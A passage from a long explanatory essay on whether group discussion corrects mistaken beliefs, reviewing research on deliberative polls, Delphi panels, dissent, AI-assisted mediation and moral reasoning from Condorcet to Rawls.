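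The average improves only if the people who are furthest off move more than the others. If the person who guessed 110 had not moved while the other two did, the average would have risen from 70 to about 77. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that in networks where everyone had equal influence, the more accurate participants revised their estimates less, and the average moved towards the truth. When one central person influenced everybody else, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

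Equal influence does not guarantee improvement either. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experimental datasets covering 2,885 people. They found the effect of a network's structure depends on how the first estimates are distributed. The results from Zurich therefore need not conflict with Becker's, and neither supports a general rule that influence helps or harms. In the Buenos Aires experiment, where groups of five could talk as well as exchange numbers, discussion seemed to reduce the error people shared.

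### Do people dig in when they hear the facts?

Groups can also become entrenched because their members resist evidence. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper called one form of this resistance "biased assimilation", the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's view and find fault with evidence that does not. In their death penalty experiment, participants on both sides also said that reading the two conflicting studies had strengthened their original view.

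Those reports may not be reliable. When other researchers repeated the experiment in the early 1990s, participants again said their views had become more extreme, but comparing their attitudes before and after did not show it. Some scepticism about unwelcome studies is also reasonable. If a person has good grounds for a belief, a study that contradicts it is more likely to be flawed than one that supports it. Biased assimilation hinders correction when the original grounds were poor, because the person will then discount evidence that could have shown her they were poor.

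Correcting people may sometimes strengthen their mistaken beliefs, which is known as the backfire effect. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave participants mock news articles, some of which included a correction. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion were more likely to believe that it did than conservatives who read no correction. If this were the usual response, telling people that they are wrong would often do harm.

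Backfire appears to be rare. In a study published in 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose politically charged subjects on which backfire seemed most likely, yet found that people generally accept factual information even when it challenges their political commitments. Participants read the corrections and did not have to concede in front of allies or opponents, so the result may not carry over fully to a heated argument. Still, it makes it unlikely that groups stay wrong because people generally recoil from facts. In the hidden-profile experiments, members often failed to mention the decisive facts or gave them too little weight.

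## What do deliberative polls change, and is the change an improvement?

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. The method guards against several of the ways in which ordinary discussion goes wrong. People of different views meet, they all start from the same information, and nobody asks them to agree. A typical poll goes like this:

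1. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public and survey them before they have seen any material.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee, whose members hold different views, has checked it for accuracy and balance.
3. Organisers assign participants at random to small groups. A moderator makes sure that the group covers the arguments on both sides, and keeps her own opinion to herself. There are no votes or shows of hands.
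4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. The panel answers in front of all the participants.
5. At the end, often after a long weekend, participants answer the original questionnaire again in confidence.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without taking part in anything else.

The control group shows how far opinions would have changed without the event. Its members go without the briefing, the experts and the weekend to think, as well as the discussion. Comparing them with participants therefore measures the effect of the whole event, but cannot show how much of that effect came from talking.

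### Small shifts in 21 polls

An analysis published in 2022 pooled 21 deliberative polls, most of them in the United States and Britain, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the group had polarised, whether its members' views had become more alike, and whether it had moved towards the initial views of its more advantaged members (men, the better educated and the better off).

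| Change in the group | Share of cases | Average size on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average view moved towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Members' views became more alike | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Average view moved towards that of advantaged members | 44.7–48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

The minus sign in the first row means the average group moved slightly towards the middle. The average answer changed by about 0.2, a fifth of the scale, so participants had not just kept their old opinions.

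To judge whether discussion distorts opinions, one has to know what an undistorted opinion would be. The researchers propose the full-consideration attitude, which is the view a person would hold with unlimited information and thought. They assume that this is the view that best fits her own values and interests, so two people can have different full-consideration attitudes to the same tax. An opinion is better the closer it comes:

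appropriateness = 1 − |current attitude − full-consideration attitude|

If someone's support for a tax is 0.7 and would fall to 0.4 after unlimited thought, her opinion has an appropriateness of 0.7. If a discussion moves her support to 0.5, the appropriateness of her opinion rises to 0.9.

This would serve as a ground truth, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe it, so they argue indirectly. Social pressure should make most groups more alike, more extreme and more like their advantaged members. Weighing reasons should instead undo the distortions people arrived with. Some people arrive with views that one-sided news has made too extreme, and others with views that are too lukewarm because they have never paid attention. If these are about equally common, weighing reasons should produce each of the three patterns in about half of all cases. Each pattern appeared about that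 often, and the researchers infer that participants were mostly weighing reasons.

The figures are good evidence against the idea that discussion routinely drives groups to extremes, but much weaker evidence of good reasoning, because other processes would produce the same figures. For example, persuasive but mistaken experts at an event might push every group 0.1 towards supporting a bad proposal. A group that moved from 0.6 to 0.7 would count as polarised, and one that moved from 0.4 to 0.5 would count as moderated. With equal numbers of both, half of the groups would polarise and the average shift away from the midpoint would be zero, although every group had moved the wrong way.

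Noise in the answers could also hide a small amount of real polarisation. The first survey determines which side a group is on, so a group that looked too extreme by chance will seem to moderate when it answers again. Discussion may not be what makes opinions more alike, either. In two later polls with control groups, Goyal and colleagues found that opinions also became less spread out on 112 of 115 questions among people who took the survey twice without deliberating.

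### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a weekend in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. They met in groups of about 13 to discuss 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 people served as controls. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on the 26 proposals that most divided Democrats from Republicans. On each one, the parties' majorities were on opposite sides, and at least 15% of each party had chosen the end of the scale.

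By Sunday, the parties' average positions had moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, the researchers found that polarisation had fallen significantly compared with the control group. Democrats and Republicans also came to like each other more. Each party had initially rated the other at about 20 degrees on a thermometer scale. Those ratings rose by 13 and 14 degrees, while the control group's hardly changed.

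Some of the largest changes were these, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour):

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
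| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |

In each of these cases, both parties moved in the same direction rather than meeting in the middle, and the gap shrank because one moved further. Republicans moved further on refugees and trade, and Democrats moved further on wages and bonds.

Convergence therefore doesn't by itself show improvement. The weekend improved the average opinion in both parties if a $15 minimum wage is a bad idea and worsened it if the policy is a good one, but the gap between the parties shrank by the same amount in either case.

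Among people who had started at 0 or 10, the two sides moved closer on all 26 proposals. Somebody at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so part of this would happen whenever people retake a survey. But the movement was significantly larger than in the control group on every proposal, so retaking the survey doesn't explain all of it.

### A year later

Most of these changes did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose back to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. The long-term effect on the overall score seemed to disappear once the researchers compared participants with the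 control group. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had also largely faded.

The researchers argue that this does not defeat the purpose of a deliberative poll, which is to record what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. That is reasonable if a government wants advice on a particular date, but it doesn't settle which of the two opinions was better. The weekend may have brought people closer to their full-consideration attitudes, in which case they lost most of the benefit within a year, or a persuasive panel may have misled them and they corrected the error after going home.

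Differences in political behaviour lasted longer. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group, and were more likely to say they would vote (91% against 86%). The researchers attribute these differences to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, felt more strongly that their opinions were worth hearing, and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress.

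The 28-point lead probably overstates the weekend's effect. Participants were already a third of a point more liberal than the controls on the ten-point score, and more of them had a degree. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers could attribute only about 2 percentage points of support for Biden to the participants' shift to the left over the weekend. Choosing one candidate over another is also not a correction in the sense used here. Of the lasting changes, only the one in knowledge of who controls Congress concerns a question with a right answer.

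### Changing who agrees with whom

A group's average can shift because individuals reconsider or because everyone drifts together. Goyal and colleagues tried to tell these apart in the two polls with control groups, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran online with Meta. One was about rules for virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the other was about generative AI and had 1,529. The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which looks at every possible pair of participants:

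τ = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that swap

If Ana supports a proposal more than Ben does both before and after the event, the pair has kept its order. τ is 1 if no pair swaps, as when everyone moves up by two points, and 0 if as many pairs swap as keep their order.

Rank correlations were lower among participants than among controls on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second, so the events reordered opinions very consistently, but the effect was modest. In the first poll, the median τ was 0.296 for controls and 0.248 for participants. τ is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped, so about 65% of pairs kept their order among controls and 62% among participants. In the second poll, the figures were 69% and 66%. Deliberation therefore swapped two or three more pairs in every hundred, on top of the more than thirty that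 swapped among people who only answered the same questions twice.

Goyal and colleagues take the reordering as a sign that participants engaged with the arguments instead of drifting towards the average. It is evidence against the simplest kind of conformity, in which everyone moves the same fraction of the way to the group's average and keeps their rank. But it is weak evidence of whether the changes were good ones. Participants who answered the second questionnaire at random would produce a τ of about zero, which would look like thorough reconsideration. If they all learned that a project would cost twice as much as they had thought, and all cut their support by two points, τ would be 1 even though everyone had changed their mind for a good reason.

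In the transcripts of the American college poll, justification strengthened the link between the support that speakers voiced and the shift in opinion, but novelty did not. One more point on the five-point justification scale raised the effect of a wholly supportive discussion from 1.6 points to about 2.1. This does not confirm deliberative theorists' hope that good reasons persuade, because the justification ratings measured the use of examples and anecdotes. A moving story about one untypical family could score as highly as sound evidence.

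### Is it the talking or the briefing?

A deliberative poll combines reading, listening to experts, talking with strangers and paying attention to the issue. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, separated some of these in a poll around New Haven, Connecticut. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, 133 people took part. Half discussed sharing tax revenue between towns and then expanding the local airport, and the other half discussed the airport first. Midway through, each half had deliberated about only one issue, so comparing them shows what effect the sessions had beyond that of being invited and briefed.

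The sessions changed opinions considerably on revenue sharing, which few residents had thought about, but only slightly on the airport, which was already a heated local issue. Part of the reason may be that people have usually heard the main arguments about a well-known controversy before they arrive. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because America in One Room produced large shifts on some of the most familiar disputes in American politics.

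*Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment in Tanzania, run after natural gas was discovered there. The researchers invited a nationally representative sample of voters to an event with experts and small-group discussions. Participants became more favourable to independent oversight of the gas revenues, to limits on government borrowing, and to selling the gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home. An earlier report on the experiment, *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2017), found that a separate treatment, which gave people information without deliberation, had no significant effect.

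If we use orthodox economic advice as a proxy for the right answers, the event improved participants' opinions on those three questions but worsened their opinion on how quickly to spend the revenue. They had strongly favoured spending it quickly from the start and became even keener to do so, which is hard to reconcile with prudence.

Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that the facilitator or the other members of a person's group had influenced the results. This is reassuring if the worry is conformity, but it is awkward for the idea that citizens correct one another. If they did so by exchanging arguments, we might expect it to matter who was in the room. The finding fits better with influences that all the groups shared, such as the expert sessions, or with people thinking harder because they knew they would have to discuss the subject. (In the transcripts that Goyal and colleagues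 studied, opinion did vary with what people said in each room, so the evidence conflicts.)

Polling people during an event can show when opinion moves. Nesta's *What actually changes people's minds in a deliberation?* describes a workshop in which 72 members of the British public divided points among six ways to reform the funding of political parties. The option of increasing public funding received 13% of the points at first, 14% after expert videos and small-group discussion, and 22% after a short segment on how Ireland, South Australia and the United States fund their parties. Everyone went through the stages in the same order and Nesta reports no control group, so the discussion may have prepared people for the examples. The result is still a warning, because South Australia's system made public funding seem feasible and support rose while many participants were still asking for evidence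 that the system worked.

Together, the experiments suggest that giving people a balanced briefing changes few policy opinions and that bringing them to an event changes more. They do not separate the effect of talking with other citizens from the effect of questioning experts. If the experts cause most of the change, a poll's conclusions depend heavily on which experts the organisers invite.

### Facts have right answers, but policies may not

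Knowledge is easier to score. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review brings together 20 to 24 voters for four or five days to study a ballot measure. They hear from both sides and from neutral experts, then write a one-page statement for the state's voters. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled experiments on 13 such reviews in five states, with more than 10,000 respondents. Each respondent read the panel's statement, the official voter guide or nothing, then judged whether factual claims about the measure were true and rated their confidence.

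Readers of the statement gave more accurate answers than non-readers, and the gain was about the same whatever their education, age, sex or interest in politics. Asian, black and Hispanic respondents gained slightly less than white respondents. Among white respondents, the share who were confidently right was about 10 percentage points higher for readers than for non-readers, compared with 7 points among Hispanic respondents. Neither prior knowledge nor faith in deliberation explained the smaller gains.

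These people read what a panel had written and did not deliberate themselves. The claims also came from the panels' statements, so the scores measure correction only if the panels had their facts right. Even so, the result contrasts with Tanzania, because here reading a single page improved people's factual beliefs without any discussion. Changing an opinion about policy may require something different from correcting a fact.

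Better-informed people probably have better opinions, other things being equal, but an opinion also depends on which facts people hear, how they weigh them and what they value. A balanced briefing doesn't guarantee an improvement. An advisory committee can make sure that both sides approve of the briefing, but if the evidence strongly favours one side, giving each side equal room could make people who started out right less sure. A researcher with no independent way to tell which side was right would record that change as moderation.

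Other researchers also disagree. Of the studies reviewed in *Deliberation and polarization*, 29 found that discussion increased polarisation and 31 found that it reduced it. Reductions were reported in 59% of the political science studies but only 16% of those in social psychology. Much of this difference may arise because psychologists less often use the safeguards of a deliberative poll, but the reviewers also suspect that studies are more likely to be published if they find what researchers in their field expect.

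That suspicion matters here because the people who developed deliberative polling wrote much of the research on it. Fishkin is an author of the analysis of 21 polls, both papers on America in One Room, and the experiments in Connecticut and Tanzania. Goyal's team includes people who built the online platform used for its polls. The foundation that helped to organise America in One Room paid for the follow-up study. Confidential questionnaires and control groups make it hard to find a change in opinion that didn't happen, and Fishkin and colleagues reported that the shifts in Dallas had faded. The researchers' interests are more likely to affect what they count as success, since less polarisation and more reordering are easy to describe as signs of better thinking even though neither measures it.

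Organisers could get closer to such a measure by asking participants for predictions. Policy arguments are partly about effects, such as how many jobs a minimum wage increase would eliminate or how much money a tax would raise. If participants estimated these figures before and after deliberating, researchers could check the estimates once a policy had taken effect, and count corrections and corruptions as they do for other factual questions. The estimates would not measure the part of the disagreement that comes from people's values.

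## Which ways of running a discussion help groups correct themselves?

The organiser of a discussion rarely knows which members are right, but she can decide when they state their answers, who talks to whom and what the moderator does. Researchers have compared many of these choices. Studies that measure accuracy mostly use numerical estimates and problems with a known best answer. Studies of ground rules, moderators and AI assistance usually measure the quality of the discussion or how much people's opinions change.

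### Answering before talking

Asking people to write down an answer before anyone speaks takes almost no effort and seems to matter a good deal. Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2017), in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, compared estimates that people reached together with the average of their independent estimates. People who had not first answered alone did significantly worse than the average, because they considered too narrow a range of numbers. When people had first answered alone, discussion beat averaging on questions where almost any number was possible, because people caught enormous errors, and did about as well as averaging where the answer had natural limits.

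In estimate-talk-estimate procedures, people answer alone, discuss the question and answer alone again, and the organiser averages the final answers. A member who remains unpersuaded can keep her estimate. Navajas and colleagues followed this sequence in the Buenos Aires experiment and found that individual errors fell by 31% on average. Averages of the final private estimates were also generally more accurate than averages of the answers that groups had agreed on.

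Discussion seems to improve accuracy more than exchanging numbers alone. In *Two to Tango*, Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011) found that pairs' accuracy improved more when they had to agree through discussion than when they agreed by trading numerical bids. However, long-term dance partners who both tended to overestimate gained nothing from working together.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method keeps the private answers but drops the meeting. The RAND Corporation designed it in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, ideally with the reasons for them, and the panellists revise. After two or three rounds, the facilitator averages the final answers. Because nobody knows who holds which view, senior or forceful members have less influence, and people can change their minds without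 embarrassment.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, tallied earlier studies. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies and less accurate in one. In 12 studies it was more accurate than the averaged answers of people who had not interacted, and in two it was less accurate. But only five of those 12 found a clear, statistically significant improvement. In the rest, the advantage was unreliable or appeared only under some conditions. Some studies also compared a panel's last round with its own first round, so a second look at the question might explain any improvement. When researchers had a control group answer again without feedback, they found the feedback useless or even harmful.

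The kind of feedback may explain this. Most experiments showed panellists the group's average but not the others' reasons. In 1996 Rowe and Wright had people revise their forecasts after seeing averages, after reading other panellists' reasons, or after no feedback. The people who read reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move closer to the truth, and their accuracy improved most. The others made larger changes that did not tend to improve their forecasts. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) similarly found that the size of a forecasting group affected how often people changed their minds but not how much their forecasts improved.

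Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, tested several formats side by side. They gave 227 students ten questions with percentage answers, such as what share of Americans were 65 or older in 2000. Eleven groups used each method:

| Method | What members did | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answered anonymously, saw the others' estimates and comments, answered again | 5.62 |
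| Estimate-talk-estimate | Answered alone, met, answered alone again | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | Traded play-money contracts whose final value depended on the true answer | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | Talked until they agreed | 7.21 |

The differences between the four methods could be due to chance. Only Delphi was significantly more accurate than the average of its members' first estimates. The questions may have left the methods little room to improve on those estimates, since percentages have natural limits and the students probably all knew much the same things. Delphi might help more when each expert knows something the others do not, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

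### When one person does most of the talking

Independent first answers do not protect a group from what happens next. Suppose that one member has more influence than the others. If her estimate is *H*, the others' average is *L*, and her share of the influence is *C*, then:

average after discussion = *CH* + (1 − *C*)*L*

If everyone in a group of *n* has equal influence, *C* is 1/*n* and the average stays where it was. If she has more influence than that, the average moves towards her estimate. This helps when her estimate is on the same side of the original average as the truth, unless the average overshoots the truth.

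Suppose five people guess 50, 60, 70, 80 and 240, an average of 100. If the true value is 75, four of the five guesses are below the average, as the truth is, so a randomly chosen leader will probably pull the group in the right direction. If the true value is 130, only one guess is above the average, so a randomly chosen leader will probably pull the group in the wrong direction.

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, compared discussion with simply exchanging estimates, using 4,000 people in groups of 20. Everyone first gave an estimate alone. Half of the groups then talked in a chatroom for three minutes, while members of the other groups only saw one another's estimates. Discussion made the group's average more accurate in 69% of cases where most members had started on the same side of that average as the true answer, and in 40% of cases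 where most had started on the opposite side. Overall, discussion helped in 54% of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. Exchanging estimates had no clear overall effect either.

Groups were significantly more likely to improve when their most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the correct answer. But talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, and an organiser who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether they will help on a given question. She can limit how much any one person speaks, though the experiment did not test whether this helps. She can also split people into several groups and average the results, as in Buenos Aires, so that no single talker misleads everyone. Becker and colleagues scored each group separately, so their results are not evidence against averaging across groups.

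### Real and appointed dissenters

Stasser and Titus studied hidden profiles, in which a group can identify the best option only by combining facts that its members hold separately. They found no benefit from giving members facts meant to make them favour different options, even though such disagreement should give members more to argue about and lead them to bring up more of what only they know.

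According to Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, giving group members different facts does not reliably make them disagree. In a 2002 study that looked at the preferences members actually formed, groups of three in which everybody preferred a different option found the best one 50% of the time, while groups that began in agreement never did. But there were only three options, so every fully divided group had one member who was right from the start. These groups might have done better because of that member rather than because of the disagreement.

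Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps a group even when none of its members is right. They gave 135 groups of three a choice among four job candidates. Three candidates were equally attractive and the fourth was better, so all the members could disagree and still all be wrong. Groups that started out agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that started out disagreeing did significantly better even when every member was wrong, and better still when one of them had preferred the best candidate. A lone dissenter helped as much as three-way disagreement. Most of the benefit came from more intensive discussion, and some from a less biased exchange of facts.

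This is good evidence that disagreement can lead a group to an answer nobody held at the start, which a vote could not do.

An organiser who has no dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view whatever she believes. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether this works as well as having a real dissenter. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the procedure. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same dissenting script in every version. In one version, she seemed to be speaking for herself. In the other three, the group knew that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. The group also knew that she agreed with the script in one of these, knew that she disagreed with it in another,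 and did not know her view in the third.

Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the apparently sincere dissenter listed more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when everybody knew that she believed what she was arguing, possibly because people don't expect to change the mind of someone who is playing a part. In an earlier experiment about compensation for an injury, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their own view, while those who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides.

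Neither experiment measured accuracy, because there is no correct amount of compensation and a longer list of solutions does not necessarily contain a better one. The participants also faced a fixed script rather than an opponent who could reply. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews in which devil's advocacy improved group decisions, perhaps because it gave the discussion more structure. Appointing a critic may therefore be worthwhile, but it is not a good reason to leave out someone who really disagrees.

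### Ground rules for like-minded groups

When everyone in a group already agrees, an organiser can change only how they talk. For *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) brought Finnish citizens together to discuss immigration in either like-minded or mixed groups. Facilitators asked participants to give reasons and respect other views. The like-minded groups did not polarise, and the groups of immigration sceptics became more favourable to immigration.

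All the groups had facilitators and rules, so the comparison could not show that the rules prevented polarisation. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund later compared like-minded groups with and without such rules, in discussions about the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups that talked freely became more extreme, and the rules counteracted this. Rules that make people give reasons may lead them to mention considerations they would otherwise leave out. Both studies measured opinions on policy, so they show that a group can avoid becoming more extreme, but not that it becomes more accurate.

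### AI mediators and moderators

Good facilitators are expensive, and several teams have built AI systems to do parts of their job. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) presents the best known, the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the statement with the most support across these predicted rankings, then revises it in response to members' criticisms.

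Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' views also moved closer together. The best-received statements included points from dissenters as well as the majority's view.

One objection is that participants never talk to each other, so they cannot question each other's reasons or explain their own. A more serious problem for error correction is that the system looks for statements people will endorse and, as its developers acknowledge, does not check facts. If everyone in a group believed the same falsehood, they would presumably endorse a well-drafted statement of it.

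Stanford's online deliberation platform automates the moderator in live video discussions among about ten people. Speakers queue for 45-second turns, which should make it harder for one person to dominate. The platform also prompts people who have said little, intervenes when someone is uncivil, and has the group vote on questions such as whether they have covered both sides of a proposal.

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports a 2021 deliberative poll on climate and energy that used the platform, with 962 participants and a control group of 661 people who did not deliberate. Opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. Participants also agreed more with four statements about climate change and its dangers, with the largest increase among those who had been most opposed to climate policies. This increase in agreement comes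 closer to measuring correction than a change in policy preferences does.

However, as in other deliberative polls, comparing participants with the control group measures only the effect of the whole event, and no group in the experiment had a human moderator. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated human moderators, which suggests that people find it acceptable, but not that they reason as well with it as with a human moderator.

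### Thinking with an AI before the discussion

AI can also be used to prepare people for a discussion without taking part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Participants read a neutral introduction to one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. They then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, writing answers to reflection questions on their own, or watching an unrelated video. Finally, each group discussed the policy by text.

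The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral and help people work out what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. The written questions covered the same points, so comparing them with the chatbot shows what the interaction added. The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which rates messages on criteria such as how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments and look for agreement.

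Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, so about 62% of them did better than the typical video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing. Writing alone did not detectably improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. The argumentative theory of reasoning would predict this pattern.

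Discourse quality scores don't measure correctness. Someone can defend a false claim politely and at length, and a person who bluntly states the right answer would score badly. The experiment had no ground truth to check opinions against. People's opinions moved by about the same total amount in all three conditions, though more of that movement came before the discussion in the chatbot condition. The scores might also be biased, because the language model that rated the messages had also talked to the participants and might score a style they had picked up from it more highly. Its ratings agreed well with those of another model and with human checks on 108 messages, which makes this bias less likely.

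The chatbot helped groups whose members had started on opposite sides. In the 88 groups without opposing views, discussions scored lower overall, and the chatbot made no detectable difference.

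## What would count as correcting a moral error?

Moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers, so researchers can't simply count how many people move toward the right answer and how many move away from it. Some changes of mind still seem better than others. A woman might turn against a harsh punishment because she learned that it doesn't deter crime, or because her friends had stopped inviting her to dinner, and most people would call only the first change an improvement.

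There are at least four standards by which a new moral judgement might be better than the old one:

- It no longer rests on a false belief about the facts.
- It fits better with the person's judgements about similar cases.
- It takes account of people whose point of view she had ignored.
- It would survive further reflection. (The full-consideration attitude, which researchers proposed for deliberative polls, is a version of this.)

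### Condorcet on slavery

The Marquis de Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also wrote against slavery. He accepted that it violated human rights, but he wanted to end it so slowly that most people born into slavery in his day would have stayed enslaved for decades. Someone who agreed with him about rights could still demand immediate emancipation.

Part of their disagreement was factual. The philosopher Agnes Tam reports in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that Condorcet expected people freed immediately to form mobs and take revenge, and the plantation economy to collapse. Later events could test such forecasts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson points out in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all tried free labour after slavery. But observers disagreed about what the results meant. White abolitionists took falling production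 and refusals to work long hours as signs that freed people were unfit for freedom. Anderson replies that freed people were growing food for themselves, recovering from injuries and enjoying family life.

Condorcet also seems to have been inconsistent. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson notes that he wanted women to have equal rights immediately because their rights were being violated, but did not apply the same reasoning to slaves. He could have answered that freeing slaves was more dangerous, so whether he was inconsistent depends partly on his forecast of that danger. He could also have made his views consistent by supporting a delay for women too.

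Most obviously, he neglected the viewpoint of the enslaved. But slaveowners had a viewpoint too, and many Latin American countries adopted gradual emancipation partly to win their cooperation. Hearing everyone is therefore not enough, because somebody still has to judge which objections are good.

If we assume that Condorcet's forecast was wrong, the standards disagree about which changes of mind would have been improvements:

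| Change of mind | Removes a false premise | Removes the inconsistency | Takes in the view of the enslaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| He learns that his forecast was wrong and drops the delay | Yes | Yes | No |
| He decides that women should wait as well | No | Yes | No |
| He listens to enslaved people and drops the delay, but still expects disorder | No | Yes | Yes |

Condorcet might have changed any of these judgements on further reflection, depending on what he went on to read, hear and think, but he might also have kept the second for the rest of his life.

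### Objections and reflection

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people can be confident in an opinion only if they have left it open to objections. He thought that all the argument in mathematics is on one side, but that on moral and political questions, most of the case for an opinion consists of answers to the arguments against it. A person who hasn't heard those arguments therefore doesn't know how good her own case is. Mill added that people learn from experience only if they discuss how to interpret it. The dispute over freed people's working hours is an example.

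Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who really believe them, and recommended a devil's advocate where no real opponents existed. He conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, and thought it mainly benefits calmer bystanders who listen to both sides. This is a weaker claim than saying that dialogue corrects the participants. Being able to answer every objection also does not prove that a view is right. Defenders of slavery, for example, published many volumes answering their critics.

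An objection often works by showing a person that her principles conflict with her judgement of a particular case. She may think, for example, that governments should always do whatever produces the most happiness, but also that they must never jail an innocent man to calm an angry crowd. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, holds that she may revise either the principle or the judgement. She starts from considered judgements, which she has made when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain or lose. The firmest of them, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, serve as "provisional fixed points". She then goes back and forth between her principles and judgements until they agree, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. A new case or argument can upset it. In the "wide" version that most philosophers prefer, she must also consider rival principles and the arguments for them,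 so other people's objections become part of the process.

Critics of reflective equilibrium object that a person who starts with terrible judgements can make them coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* discusses the extreme case of someone convinced that morality requires killing at random. Defenders reply that a person who has weighed all the relevant arguments usually has a more credible view than one who hasn't, and that two people who reach different equilibria can retrace their steps to find where they began to disagree. Retracing their steps is sensible, but it may not lead them to agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community in which every member was guaranteed to reach their own equilibrium, and found it surprisingly hard to get the community to converge on a small number of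 equilibria.

Reflection may also fail to remove biases that nobody would defend. In one study that the encyclopedia cites, the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), Anderson argues that reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists, because white abolitionists shared authoritarian, biblical and racist premises with slavery's defenders. If applied strictly, the condition that a judge should have nothing to gain or lose would also exclude an enslaved person's judgement of slavery along with her owner's.

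### Agreement among everyone affected

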